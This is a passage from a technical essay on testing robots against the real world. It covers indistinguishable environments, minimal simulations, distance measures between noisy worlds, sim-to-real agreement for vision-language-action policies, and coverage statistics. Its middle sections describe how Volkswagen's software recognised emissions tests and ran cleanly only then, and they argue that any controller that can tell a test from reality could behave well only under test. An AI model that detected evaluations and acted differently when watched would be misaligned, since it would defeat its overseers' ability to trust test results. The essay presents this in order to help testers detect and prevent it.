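⌈2(v_max − v_min) / (v̂_max − v̂_min)⌉

where v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest speeds in the imitated line, the same symbols with hats are those in the laboratory, and the brackets mean rounding up. The factor of 2 arises because a car can gain or lose only half the laboratory's speed range on a car that drives in the middle of it. If the cars are the same in both worlds, the slowdown is 2.

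Some illusions have no finite slowdown. Shell and O'Kane describe a robot that moves in steps of one third of a unit, and a second robot that has to imitate it with steps of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. No finite number of these steps adds up to exactly one third, but the sensor tolerates a small error, so the second robot can always get close enough. The tolerance halves with every third of a unit from the start, so the imitation takes more and more steps as the robot moves away, and no fixed time limit is enough for every position.

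A laboratory robot can also spoil the illusion if its sensor is finer than that of the robot it imitates, because its readings may contain details that the other sensor would miss. A small program that discards these details can solve the problem. Making the readings coarser in the same way in both worlds preserves the illusion.

For a physical demonstration, Shell and O'Kane imitated an endless field of obstacles in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The robot under test stood still in the middle, eight others took the positions of nearby obstacles, and a tenth waited out of view. If at most m obstacles are visible at once, m + 1 robots are enough.

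Simulations compared three ways of directing the robots. Assigning positions to minimise total travel was faster than assigning them from left to right. Sending spare robots ahead to where obstacles would next come into view was faster still. When spare robots were not sent ahead, adding robots made the illusion slower, presumably because the robots had to avoid one another. Even an efficient version had a slowdown of about 9, so a ten-minute drive would take about an hour and a half.

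The definition covers only the sensors in the model, and only the moments when a scene is ready. In the obstacle field, the robot's wheels don't turn and minutes may pass between scenes, so a wheel sensor or a clock would reveal the difference. Testers would have to control those readings too, and pause the robot's software while the scenery moves.

### Making the differences useless

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) accepts that a simulation will differ from reality and tries to stop controllers from relying on the differences. Jakobi wanted to evolve controllers, which means testing hundreds of thousands of variants and keeping the best. Evolving simple collision avoidance on a real robot had taken 65 hours.

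A *minimal simulation* models only a *base set* of interactions between the robot and its surroundings, just enough for the task. All other features that a controller could use are *implementation aspects*, which exist only because the program needs some value for them. The designer varies these at random between trials, enough that a controller relying on them can't succeed consistently. The designer also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the model might be wrong, so that successful controllers have to tolerate such errors.

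Adding the same kind of noise to every trial isn't enough. In earlier experiments by Jakobi and colleagues, the simulated readings were always noisier than the real ones. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, and these did reliably well in simulation but failed on the real robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a robot 5.8 centimetres across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of code and two tables with 152 values in total. It modelled the maze as an endless corridor, because the robot's infrared sensors reach only about eight centimetres and, at that range, a T-maze looks like a corridor almost everywhere. The corridor model is wrong at the junction, so the simulated readings there were implementation aspects. Controllers that succeeded reliably in the simulation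 were also very robust in the real maze. In a second experiment, evolved controllers steered a different robot towards a triangle rather than a square in very noisy conditions.

A virtual world generator has to produce a world in the same class as the real one. Jakobi's simulated worlds can all lie outside that class, as long as every feature a controller can rely on in all of them also exists in reality. The designer therefore has to recognise which features are artificial, which Jakobi considers the hardest part of the method. If the simulation varies too much, no successful controller evolves.

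### The Volkswagen test bench

Jakobi's controllers came to depend on artificial noise without anyone intending it, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised a test. American regulators measure a car's exhaust on a *dynamometer*, a test bench that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a published schedule of speeds.

Volkswagen admitted in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* that its engineers had written software to recognise the speed schedules of official emissions tests. They wrote it after supervisors realised in 2006 that the company could not design a diesel engine that met new limits on nitrogen oxides and also attracted enough buyers. During a test, the car ran in a "dyno mode" that met the limits. Otherwise it ran in a "street mode" with much weaker emission controls, and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted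 amount of nitrogen oxides.

In the larger, 3.0-litre engines, the software changed the dose of AdBlue, a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using less on the road allowed a smaller tank and more trunk space. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the recognition method from the engine control computer's software. When the engine started, the program checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. It then compared the distance travelled at each moment with upper and lower limits for several test schedules. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every schedule, the program ruled out a test. For some schedules, later versions also ruled out a test if the steering wheel was more than 20 degrees off centre for over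 a second. The outcome could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust the engine recirculated to reduce nitrogen oxides.

This design treated the car as under test until something ruled that out, so its mistakes would make the car run cleaner than intended on the road rather than dirtier than intended on the test bench. The driver is part of the control computer's environment. A driver who happened to follow a test schedule on a straight road would produce the same speeds and steering angles as a test, so software that used only those signals would have to run the engine cleanly there too.

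According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen's engineers suspected in 2012 that something similar was happening. Parts were failing in customers' cars, apparently because the cars stayed in dyno mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. The engineers decided to start the cars in street mode and switch when the software detected a test. They also activated the steering check, since nobody turns the steering wheel on a dynamometer. With this extra signal, the software could distinguish test runs from road trips that it previously could not tell apart from them. Volkswagen later installed the change in cars already on the road and told customers it was an improvement.

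Repeating the standard test would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed it every time. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead. Two of their three vehicles, both Volkswagen diesels, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed instructions and disclosed the two modes in August 2015. The company pleaded guilty to three felony counts in March 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

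Much simpler signals can also reveal a test. Contag and colleagues recount that from 1991 to 1995 General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture and exceeded carbon monoxide limits when the air conditioning was on. Official tests took place with it off. They also found a timer in the Fiat 500X's software that made the car clean its nitrogen oxide catalyst less often beginning 1,600 seconds after the engine started, roughly when standard tests end. At the time of their paper, the manufacturer had not acknowledged the timer as a device for evading tests.

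### Finding differences that a controller could use

If a control signal gives different readings in the test world and the real one, a controller can use it to tell which world it is in and then behave well only in the test, unless carrying out the signal already decides the verdict. If every signal gives the same readings in both worlds, no deterministic controller can do this, whoever designed it. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence when the test world lies outside the real world's equivalence class, and testers then need some other reason to believe that the controller doesn't use the difference.

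Testers can start by comparing every sensor's readings in both worlds, including sensors that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the steering angle sensor in an exhaust test. The clock and the test schedule matter too. Testers can easily remove some differences, for instance by turning the steering wheel on the bench, and can vary others from run to run, as Jakobi did, so that no fixed temperature, duration or sequence of speeds identifies a test.

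Regulators have also started to look directly for software that recognizes tests. A week after it publicly accused Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method that relies only on vehicle tests and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars.

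Varied tests can still miss a signal that nobody thought to vary, so it also helps to examine the software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches a car's software for comparisons between the distance driven and known test schedules. It found potential cheating code in 406 of 926 software versions. But the search targets Volkswagen's method, so it would not find a simple timer like the one in the Fiat.

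## Noise and worlds that are only nearly alike

Real sensors make random errors, so two identical runs in the same world can give a robot different readings. If the ring robot's sensor misses one door in twenty, for example, repeated trips round the same ring produce different histories. Weinstein and LaValle's definition does not allow for noise, because it requires equal readings for every control signal. With noise, we have to compare the probabilities of histories instead.

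### Equal probabilities

The probability of a history is the product of two factors:

P(history) = W × C

The probability of a history of commands and readings is W × C. W is the product of the probabilities of the readings, each given the commands and readings before it, and C is the corresponding product for the commands. W depends only on the world, and C depends only on the software. Two noisy worlds are indistinguishable if W is the same in both for every possible history, because any given software then produces each history with the same probability in both worlds.

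This also covers controllers that make random choices. In a noise-free world, W is 1 for the readings that the commands produce and 0 for all others. Two indistinguishable worlds therefore give a randomized controller the same histories with the same probabilities. A verdict that depends only on the history is equally likely to be a pass in both worlds, although one run may pass and the next fail.

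Physical worlds almost never meet this condition, so applying the definition strictly puts nearly every real place in a class of its own. If the sensor misses each door with a probability of exactly 5%, A2, A4 and A6 still form one class. But if one door in A6 is dirty and the sensor misses it 5.1% of the time, A6 no longer belongs to that class. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object to exact equality because the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments, and a tiny change in an estimate can separate two states that were equivalent before.

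### Total variation distance

A more useful question is how much the probabilities differ. Let P and P′ be the probabilities of histories in two worlds, for the same controller and the same number of steps. The *total variation distance* between them is

d = max |P(A) − P′(A)| = ½ Σ |P(history) − P′(history)|

where A can be any set of histories and the sum runs over all histories. To get the largest difference, put into A every history that is more likely in the first world. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the excess inside A equals the shortfall outside it, and each is half of the sum.

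Any event that the history records is a set of histories, so its probability differs by at most d between the two worlds. If a robot passes 98% of its runs in one world and d is 0.05, it passes at least 93% in the other, provided that the history determines whether a run passes. The bound doesn't apply to the cat that the door sensor cannot detect. Testers can include the cat by adding footage from their own camera to the record, but d may be much larger for the longer record.

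Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, interpret d in another way. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of two starting states, and an observer who sees only the resulting sequence of readings has to guess which state was chosen. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + d/2, which rises from chance level at d = 0 to certainty at d = 1.

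The distance d depends on the controller. It is zero for a robot that never goes near the dirty door, and it grows with every visit for a robot that keeps returning. A guarantee for all controllers must use the largest d that any of them can produce.

### How differences add up

Suppose a door gives the reading "door" with probability 90% in one world and 95% in another. After one reading, d is 0.05 and the best guess is right 52.5% of the time. After ten independent readings, d is 0.25. To be wrong only 5% of the time in either world, the robot needs about

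n = [1.645 × (√(0.90 × 0.10) + √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 290

readings. The figure 1.645 appears because a normal distribution has 5% of its probability more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The robot guesses "95%" if at least 270 of the 290 readings are "door". By then d is about 0.9, so two worlds that are practically the same in a short test are easy to tell apart in a long one. The readings have to be independent, though. If glare on the sensor lasts for the whole run, 290 readings may be worth little more than one.

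We can also start from a limit on each step. Suppose that after any given history, the distributions of the next reading in the two worlds differ by at most ε. We can then imagine drawing both readings together so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs agree all the way through k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, so

d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A pass rate of 99% in one world then guarantees only about 36% in the other. To keep the bound at 0.05, testers would have to show that no step differs by more than about 0.00005.

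Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound holds in general. The worst case is an alarm that goes off with probability 0.001 at each step in one world and never in the other. A single alarm identifies the first world, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 0.63. Other differences of 0.001 per step are much harder to detect. If the chance of reading "door" is 90% in one world and 90.1% in the other, d after 1,000 independent readings is only about 0.04. The bound therefore guarantees little here, but it doesn't show that the worlds are far apart.

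### Why nearness gives no partition

The triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C), allows environments A and C to be twice as far apart as either is from B. For example, suppose a sensor detects a door with probability 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96 in three corridors, and two corridors count as alike if these probabilities differ by at most 0.04. The first corridor is like the second and the second is like the third, but the first and third differ by 0.06, so they are not alike.

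The ends of such a chain can have nothing in common if it is long enough. In a row of 101 corridors with detection probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, neighbours differ by only 0.01. Yet the sensor never detects a door in the first corridor and always detects one in the last. Merging all neighbours would put every corridor in one class.

Bian and Abate use a chain like this to show that one published definition of approximate equivalence is too weak. That definition compares only the chances of moving into sets that contain all the neighbours of their members. Any such set that contains one link of the chain must contain the whole chain. The definition therefore counts two states that lead to opposite ends as close, even though one reaches a particular outcome within two steps with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

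Ferns and colleagues suggest choosing some states as seeds and grouping every other state with a seed that lies within the tolerance. The groups depend on which seeds are chosen. If the middle corridor is the seed, all three corridors form one group, but if the first is the seed, the third needs its own group. A tester can still use these groups, since every member is close to its seed. But two members of one group may be up to twice the tolerance apart, and two very similar worlds may lie in different groups.

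### Distances between states

Computing d directly means adding up over all histories, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Approximate bisimulation* replaces this with a check on single moves. It is a symmetric set R of pairs of states in which paired states have equal readings and

P(s′ → R(T)) ≥ P(s → T) − ε

for every pair (s, s′) and every set of states T. Here R(T) contains all states paired with a member of T. In words, whatever s may do next, s′ does something that matches it with a probability at most ε lower. Exact bisimulation, described earlier for noise-free worlds, corresponds to ε = 0. Bian and Abate's model has no commands, because a fixed controller and its world together form a single random process. For a guarantee that covers every controller, the condition has to hold for each command.

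If two starting states form such a pair, the bound 1 − (1 − ε)^k applies to their histories. For a finite model, a computer can find the largest R in time that grows no faster than the seventh power of the number of states. This can be slow, but it avoids listing the histories.

The method also justifies using representatives, with a known limit on the error. Bian and Abate divide a continuous range of states into cells, pick one state from each, and calculate with only those states. In their example, the chance of rain depends on yesterday's rain and on the humidity, which they divide into 1,000 intervals. The small model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The exact answer is 0.3658, so the error is well within the guaranteed limit.

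Failing to find an approximate bisimulation between two worlds doesn't prove that their histories differ. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides the third reading in both worlds, but the toss happens at the first step in one and at the second step in the other. Each history has the same probability in both worlds, but no approximate bisimulation with ε below ½ pairs their starting states, because after one step the outcome is already fixed in the first world but not in the second.

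A *bisimulation metric* also takes into account how much a difference matters. Ferns and colleagues give each state and command a reward r between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With the weights they suggest, the distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = max over u of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, u) − r(s′, u)| + γ·K(P(s, u), P(s′, u))]

where P(s, u) is the distribution of the next state after command u. K is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other, if moving probability between two states costs the amount moved times the distance between them. K thus depends on the distances being computed, so the program starts with all of them at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle.

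Suppose every command takes a robot to its charger with probability 0.90 from one state and 0.91 from another, and otherwise to a dead end. The robot then stays where it is, and only the charger gives a reward, 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the bisimulation distance between the two states is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If the charger's reward were 0.1, this distance would be a tenth as large, but the total variation distance between the next-state distributions would still be 0.01. The bisimulation distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. The best achievable total discounted reward from the two states can differ by at most this distance divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.09 here. This limit applies to an ideal controller that knows the full state, so a tester can't use it to predict how much a particular robot's results will differ.

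Ferns and colleagues also tried a simpler metric based on total variation. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but with a high discount factor it jumped from merging almost no states to merging all of them as the tolerance rose. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends their metrics to continuous states.

### Simulated and real robots

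Nobody can calculate d between a real kitchen and a simulated one, because nobody knows all the probabilities. Researchers instead run the same controllers in both and compare success rates. If the testers' record includes whether each run succeeded, d for that record is at least as large as any difference in the true success rates.

Most recent comparisons use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Roboticists call a trained controller a *policy*. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones, even if every simulated score is 20 points too low. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore adds the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulation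 ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies, so mixing up two nearly equal policies raises it only slightly.

High correlations are common in small studies. *DREAM* (2026) compares three policies on two tasks in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, each computed from only three points, one per policy. The rankings were all correct, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case. *WorldComposer* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks.

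Other researchers replace the simulator's physics with a *learned video model*, a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's command. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) finds strong correlations between scores in the model and in reality on four tasks with 20 starting arrangements each, though policies scored slightly higher in the model. These arrangements came from the same distribution as the model's training data, so agreement might be worse in unfamiliar scenes. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses such a model to repeat a real-world comparison of eight policies, and uses GPT-4o, a language model, to judge success. The ranking closely matched the real one, and agreement improved with the number of trials.

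Simulation can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are far off. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine combinations of scene and task, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 points. In the ninth, which involved a cup, the first policy succeeded in 40% of real runs and 37.5% of simulated ones, and the second in 35% and 73.75%. Sampling error aside, d for the second policy is at least 0.39. The rank violation is only 0.05, because the policies' real success rates differed by only 5 points.

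The broadest comparison is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), with five policies, nine table-top tasks and three simulators. It uses 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, and measures agreement by the correlation between the simulated and real rankings:

| What changed in the scene | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as light or blur | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
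| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Objects | 0.50 | not available | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real robot's exactly when the wording changed, but was no better than chance when the appearance changed. Under changes in appearance, it ranked π0-FAST second and GR00T N1.7 fourth, while on the real robot GR00T N1.7 came first and π0-FAST last. Agreement under one kind of change is therefore poor evidence of agreement under another. The real rankings are also uncertain. Each policy had only 45 real runs per kind of change (nine tasks with five runs each), which gives its success rate a standard error of up to about seven percentage points.

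The simulators also differed in which changes lowered success most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects lowered it most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes lowered success most. Brief training of the policies in REALM, with ten demonstrations per task, raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to about 0.88. With 20 demonstrations, the policies' sensitivity to different changes in simulation matched reality less well than without extra training. Such training also changes the controller, so the simulated results no longer apply to the original one.

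### Small changes that matter to a controller

People would usually put two kitchen scenes in the same class if they differed only by a slight shift of the camera. But the robot's readings differ between the two scenes, so its controller may not treat them alike. *VLATest* (2024), an early large test of this, used ten kinds of random change to generate 18,604 simulated scenes for seven vision-language-action models and four tasks.

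*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes one thing at a time in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The table shows the average loss for ten models and the results for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best.

| Change | Average loss, in percentage points | Success of OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 62 | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% |
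| Image noise | 40 | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5% |
| Background | 23 | 92.4% |

New wording caused only a modest loss because the models largely ignored the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. The controller received the instruction as input but didn't use the difference it needed to tell the tasks apart. It therefore grouped worlds differently from people, merging some that people separate as well as splitting some that they treat as the same.

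Newer models do better on these tests. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates of 69.7% with a moved camera, 66.0% with a new starting pose and 98.3% with different lighting. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model with a 96.75% success rate on the standard tasks scored 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions without further training.

Disturbances can change the ranking of models too. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models 93,800 times with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and faulty position sensors. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that tied at 95% without disturbances scored 57% and 50% with them. Distracting text in the instruction made two models fail nearly every time, even at its mildest level, while the other five kept 60–73% of their usual success rate.

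Some of these failures are not the controller's fault. Some disturbances remove information, for example by making the instruction ambiguous, while the test still requires the original goal. There may then be no controller that passes reliably, as in the example of the cat that might be asleep on either side of the starting door.

A success rate also doesn't show whether the robot moved differently. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared paths in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*. They took 1,864 successful simulated runs by five models and repeated each run five times, making a different change each time, which gave 9,320 pairs of runs. A synonym for the verb, an irrelevant object or different brightness should leave the path much the same. Moving the target or telling the robot not to do the task should change it. These *metamorphic* tests require only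 an expectation of how two paths should compare, so testers don't have to define a correct path.

They measure how far apart two paths are by the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that could connect two walkers, one on each path, if neither may turn back. Under the loosest limit, 0.3 metres, adding the irrelevant object violated expectations more often than any other change in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. The object was always 0.1 metres from the target.

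The total number of violations is less informative because Valle and colleagues set their three limits at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they observed, which largely decides in advance how many pairs exceed each one. The limits were exceeded by 77%, 48% and 25% of all pairs. A different path can also be just as good. With the strictest limit, 3,527 pairs violated expectations although the usual check of the robot's goal found no failure. Some models use random numbers when they plan, so testers should also measure how much the paths differ in an unchanged scene.

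### Repeating a measurement

Noise can also make two laboratories disagree about the same robot. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, applied a standard positioning test to an industrial arm and a humanoid robot. The arm's average error was 0.017 millimetres in all three trials, while the humanoid's changed noticeably from trial to trial.

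Weng and colleagues call a measurement accurate if it probably lies within γ of the true value, and repeatable if two laboratories would probably report exactly the same number. To make an accurate measurement repeatable, they divide the possible results into fixed bins and report the midpoint of the bin that contains the result. Wider bins improve repeatability but reduce accuracy. For the humanoid they chose γ = 0.1 millimetres, which led to bins about 0.19 millimetres wide and a possible total error of 0.195 millimetres. Of 200 repeated measurements, 196 gave the same number as the first. In simulated tests of a driverless car's collision risk, 95 of 100 pairs of measurements agreed exactly.

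These results are better than the theory behind them. Weng and colleagues state that any two measurements of the humanoid agree with at least 90% probability, wherever the bins begin. This can't be right, because the true value may lie on the edge between two bins. If the true value is exactly 2 millimetres and a bin ends there, one laboratory may measure 1.99 and the other 2.01. When results are equally likely to fall on either side, two laboratories disagree half the time, however many tests they run. Any partition of a continuous scale into bins separates some values that are nearly equal.

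Earlier methods avoided this by placing the bin edges at random, which Weng and colleagues do not require. If both laboratories use the same randomly placed edges, two results 0.01 millimetres apart fall into different bins only about 5% of the time, wherever the true value lies.

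## What coverage of classes can and cannot show

Suppose a company reports that it has tested its delivery robot in 95% of scenario classes. This figure alone does not show how safe the robot is, or even how much testing the company has done. If there are 20 classes, the company could reach 95% with 19 runs, one per class.

A more useful report would state that software version 4.2, with the standard sensors, completed ten-minute runs in 190 of the 200 classes on an attached list, that these classes make up about 99% of the robot's trips, and that an observer in the building saw no collisions. The observer is needed because the verdict has to include harms that the robot's sensors miss. Run length matters because the number of possible classes grows very quickly with it.

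### How many classes there are

A robot with two commands and two possible readings, like the ring robot, has 15 possible command sequences of up to three moves: one empty, two of one command, four of two and eight of three. If we assume nothing about its surroundings except that the same commands always have the same result, the world determines the reading at the end of each sequence. Two worlds are the same to the robot over three moves exactly when all 15 readings agree, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 classes. None is empty, because each sequence could lead to a different place, and each place could have either reading.

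With m commands, r readings and up to k moves, the number of classes is

r^(1 + m + m² + … + m^k)

| Moves | Command sequences | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 |
| 3 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Testing one five-move class per second would take about 290 billion years, and five moves aren't even enough to walk round A6.

Testing one version of the software requires far fewer tests than there are classes. A deterministic controller receives four readings in a three-move run, each with two possible values, so it can have only 2⁴ = 16 histories. Each history fits 2,048 of the 32,768 classes, and the controller acts the same in all of them. Sixteen well-chosen worlds therefore show everything this controller can do in three moves, but an update may require a different sixteen. In longer runs, even the histories are too numerous to test. A sensor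 with two possible readings that reports ten times a second can produce 2⁶⁰⁰ different records in one minute, a number with 181 digits.

Testers can reduce these numbers only by assuming something about the world, such as that it has few states. If the robot is on a ring of at most six cells, there are 106 classes, however long it walks. This is the number of door patterns whose shortest repeating unit is one to six cells long (2 + 2 + 6 + 12 + 30 + 54). The limit on ring size plays the same role as the limit on a controller's hidden states in complete test suites. If the assumption is false, a much larger ring with one missing door can be indistinguishable from A4 for hundreds of steps.

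Engineers can also assume that results vary smoothly. Suppose a car stops 0.6 metres short of an obstacle, and engineers know that a change of one kilometre per hour alters this distance by at most 0.2 metres. The result then also holds for speeds up to three kilometres per hour higher or lower. Seven such tests, each with the same margin, can cover all speeds from 30 to 72 kilometres per hour. But if the software switches to a different braking program at 50, the distance may jump at that speed, and the tests no longer cover the whole range.

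A company can also limit where a robot operates. A robot that works only in three surveyed buildings has to handle only three floor plans. This no longer holds if someone moves a wall or sends the robot to a fourth building.

Even with such limits, the lists are long. In a project from June 2023 to April 2024, engineers at SwRI, a research institute in Texas, listed the operating conditions and driving skills of an automated shuttle and an off-road military vehicle. In some cases, combining these gave hundreds of thousands of possible test scenarios. The engineers scored the scenarios by features such as how often they occur and how serious a failure would be. Random selection kept coverage high but made little use of the scores, so they also tried a method that balanced coverage with the scores.

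### Share of classes and share of operation

Classes differ greatly in how often they occur. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. One version of the classification had 175 observed classes. The three most common occurred about 11,000 times each and together made up about 29% of the segments. A tester who tried every class except these three would report 98% coverage while missing more than a quarter of the driving.

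When biologists survey a forest, the species they find may make up only half of all its species but include almost all of its animals, if the missing species are rare. *STADS* (2018) applies biologists' survey methods to software testing and separates two measures. *Species coverage* is the share of all species that the survey has found, and *sample coverage* is the share of all individuals that belong to those species. In robot testing, the species correspond to classes of environments and the individuals to runs in real operation.

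Testers need the total number of classes to calculate species coverage, but they can estimate sample coverage just from how often each class has occurred so far.

### The Good–Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate while working on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). Suppose a company picks 1,000 independent runs at random from a robot's real operation and sorts them into classes. If n is the number of runs and n₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once, the estimated share of operation in classes not yet seen is

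U = n₁ / n

If 40 classes occur exactly once, U is 40/1,000, or 4%.

To see why, imagine that any one of the 1,000 runs had come last. Its class would have been new if and only if no other run had reached it. This is true of 40 runs, or 4%, so the next run should have about a 4% chance of reaching a new class.

The algebra confirms this. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of operation, the average value of n₁/n is

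Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

which is exactly the average untested share after n − 1 runs. One more run hardly changes it. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.6/n. For 1,000 runs, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 4%. With 10,000 runs it falls to about 0.8 points.

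The untested share also varies by chance from one set of runs to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the same estimate for a different purpose, gives a limit that holds for any distribution of classes. For n runs, the probability that the share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). With 1,000 runs, the share has at most a 5% chance of being 5.5 percentage points or more above its average.

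The estimate depends on the list of classes, just as ordinary coverage does. If testers sort the 1,000 runs only into day and night, each class occurs hundreds of times and the estimate is zero. If they sort them by the exact second at which each run began, nearly every class occurs once and the estimate is close to 100%. A low figure is useful only if the classes are narrow enough that testers can infer something about the other runs in a class from one of them.

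The estimate also gives only a total. The missing 4% could be one fairly common class that didn't happen to occur, or thousands of rare ones. The calculation also doesn't show whether the robot would pass in them. A class that has occurred only once is hardly well tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a study of machine learning in small sensing devices, therefore extends the Good–Turing idea to classes with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

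### The rule of three

Suppose the robot passed all 1,000 of these runs. If its failure rate in real operation is θ, it has a chance of (1 − θ)ⁿ of passing n independent runs. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%.

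The bound covers classes that testers have not yet seen, which make up an estimated 4% of operation. It covers them because the 40 classes that occurred once are a sample of what new classes are like. If the robot failed in most new classes, it would probably have failed in some of those 40 runs.

But the bound applies to the average failure rate over all operation, not to each class. Suppose the robot hits every wheelchair it meets, and wheelchairs appear in one run in a thousand. The chance that 1,000 runs include no wheelchair is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the robot could easily finish with a clean record despite failing every time in this class.

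For rare accidents, the rule of three requires a lot of driving. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target, a company needs about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 vehicles about three and a half years of continuous driving. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. If the company updates the software in the meantime, the hours driven with the old version count only to the extent that the new version behaves the same.

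### Why hand-picked tests don't qualify

Both calculations require runs that are independent and drawn at random from real operation. Suppose instead that a tester chooses 500 classes and runs two tests in each. No class occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the untested share is zero. If the tester instead runs one test in each of 1,000 classes, the estimate is 100%. The tester's choices determine both estimates, so neither measures how much of the robot's real operation falls in untested classes.

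The rule of three fails for the same reason. A thousand successful runs on dry roads put no upper limit on the failure rate in the rain. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since testers often choose difficult situations on purpose. A robot that fails in 5% of these may fail much less often in ordinary use. Random runs can be too similar to each other. A thousand trips down one street on one afternoon share the same weather, traffic and roadworks, so they provide far less information than a thousand trips spread over a year.

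Testers can correct for a deliberate choice of classes if they know how common each one is. Suppose heavy traffic makes up 10% of operation, and the robot fails 5% of random tests in heavy traffic and 1% of random tests in all other conditions. The overall failure rate is then about 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.4%. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) discusses how to estimate a vehicle's risk from scenario-based tests of this kind and how certain the estimate is. Weighting can't correct for a class that is missing from the list, because that class has neither a weight nor a test.

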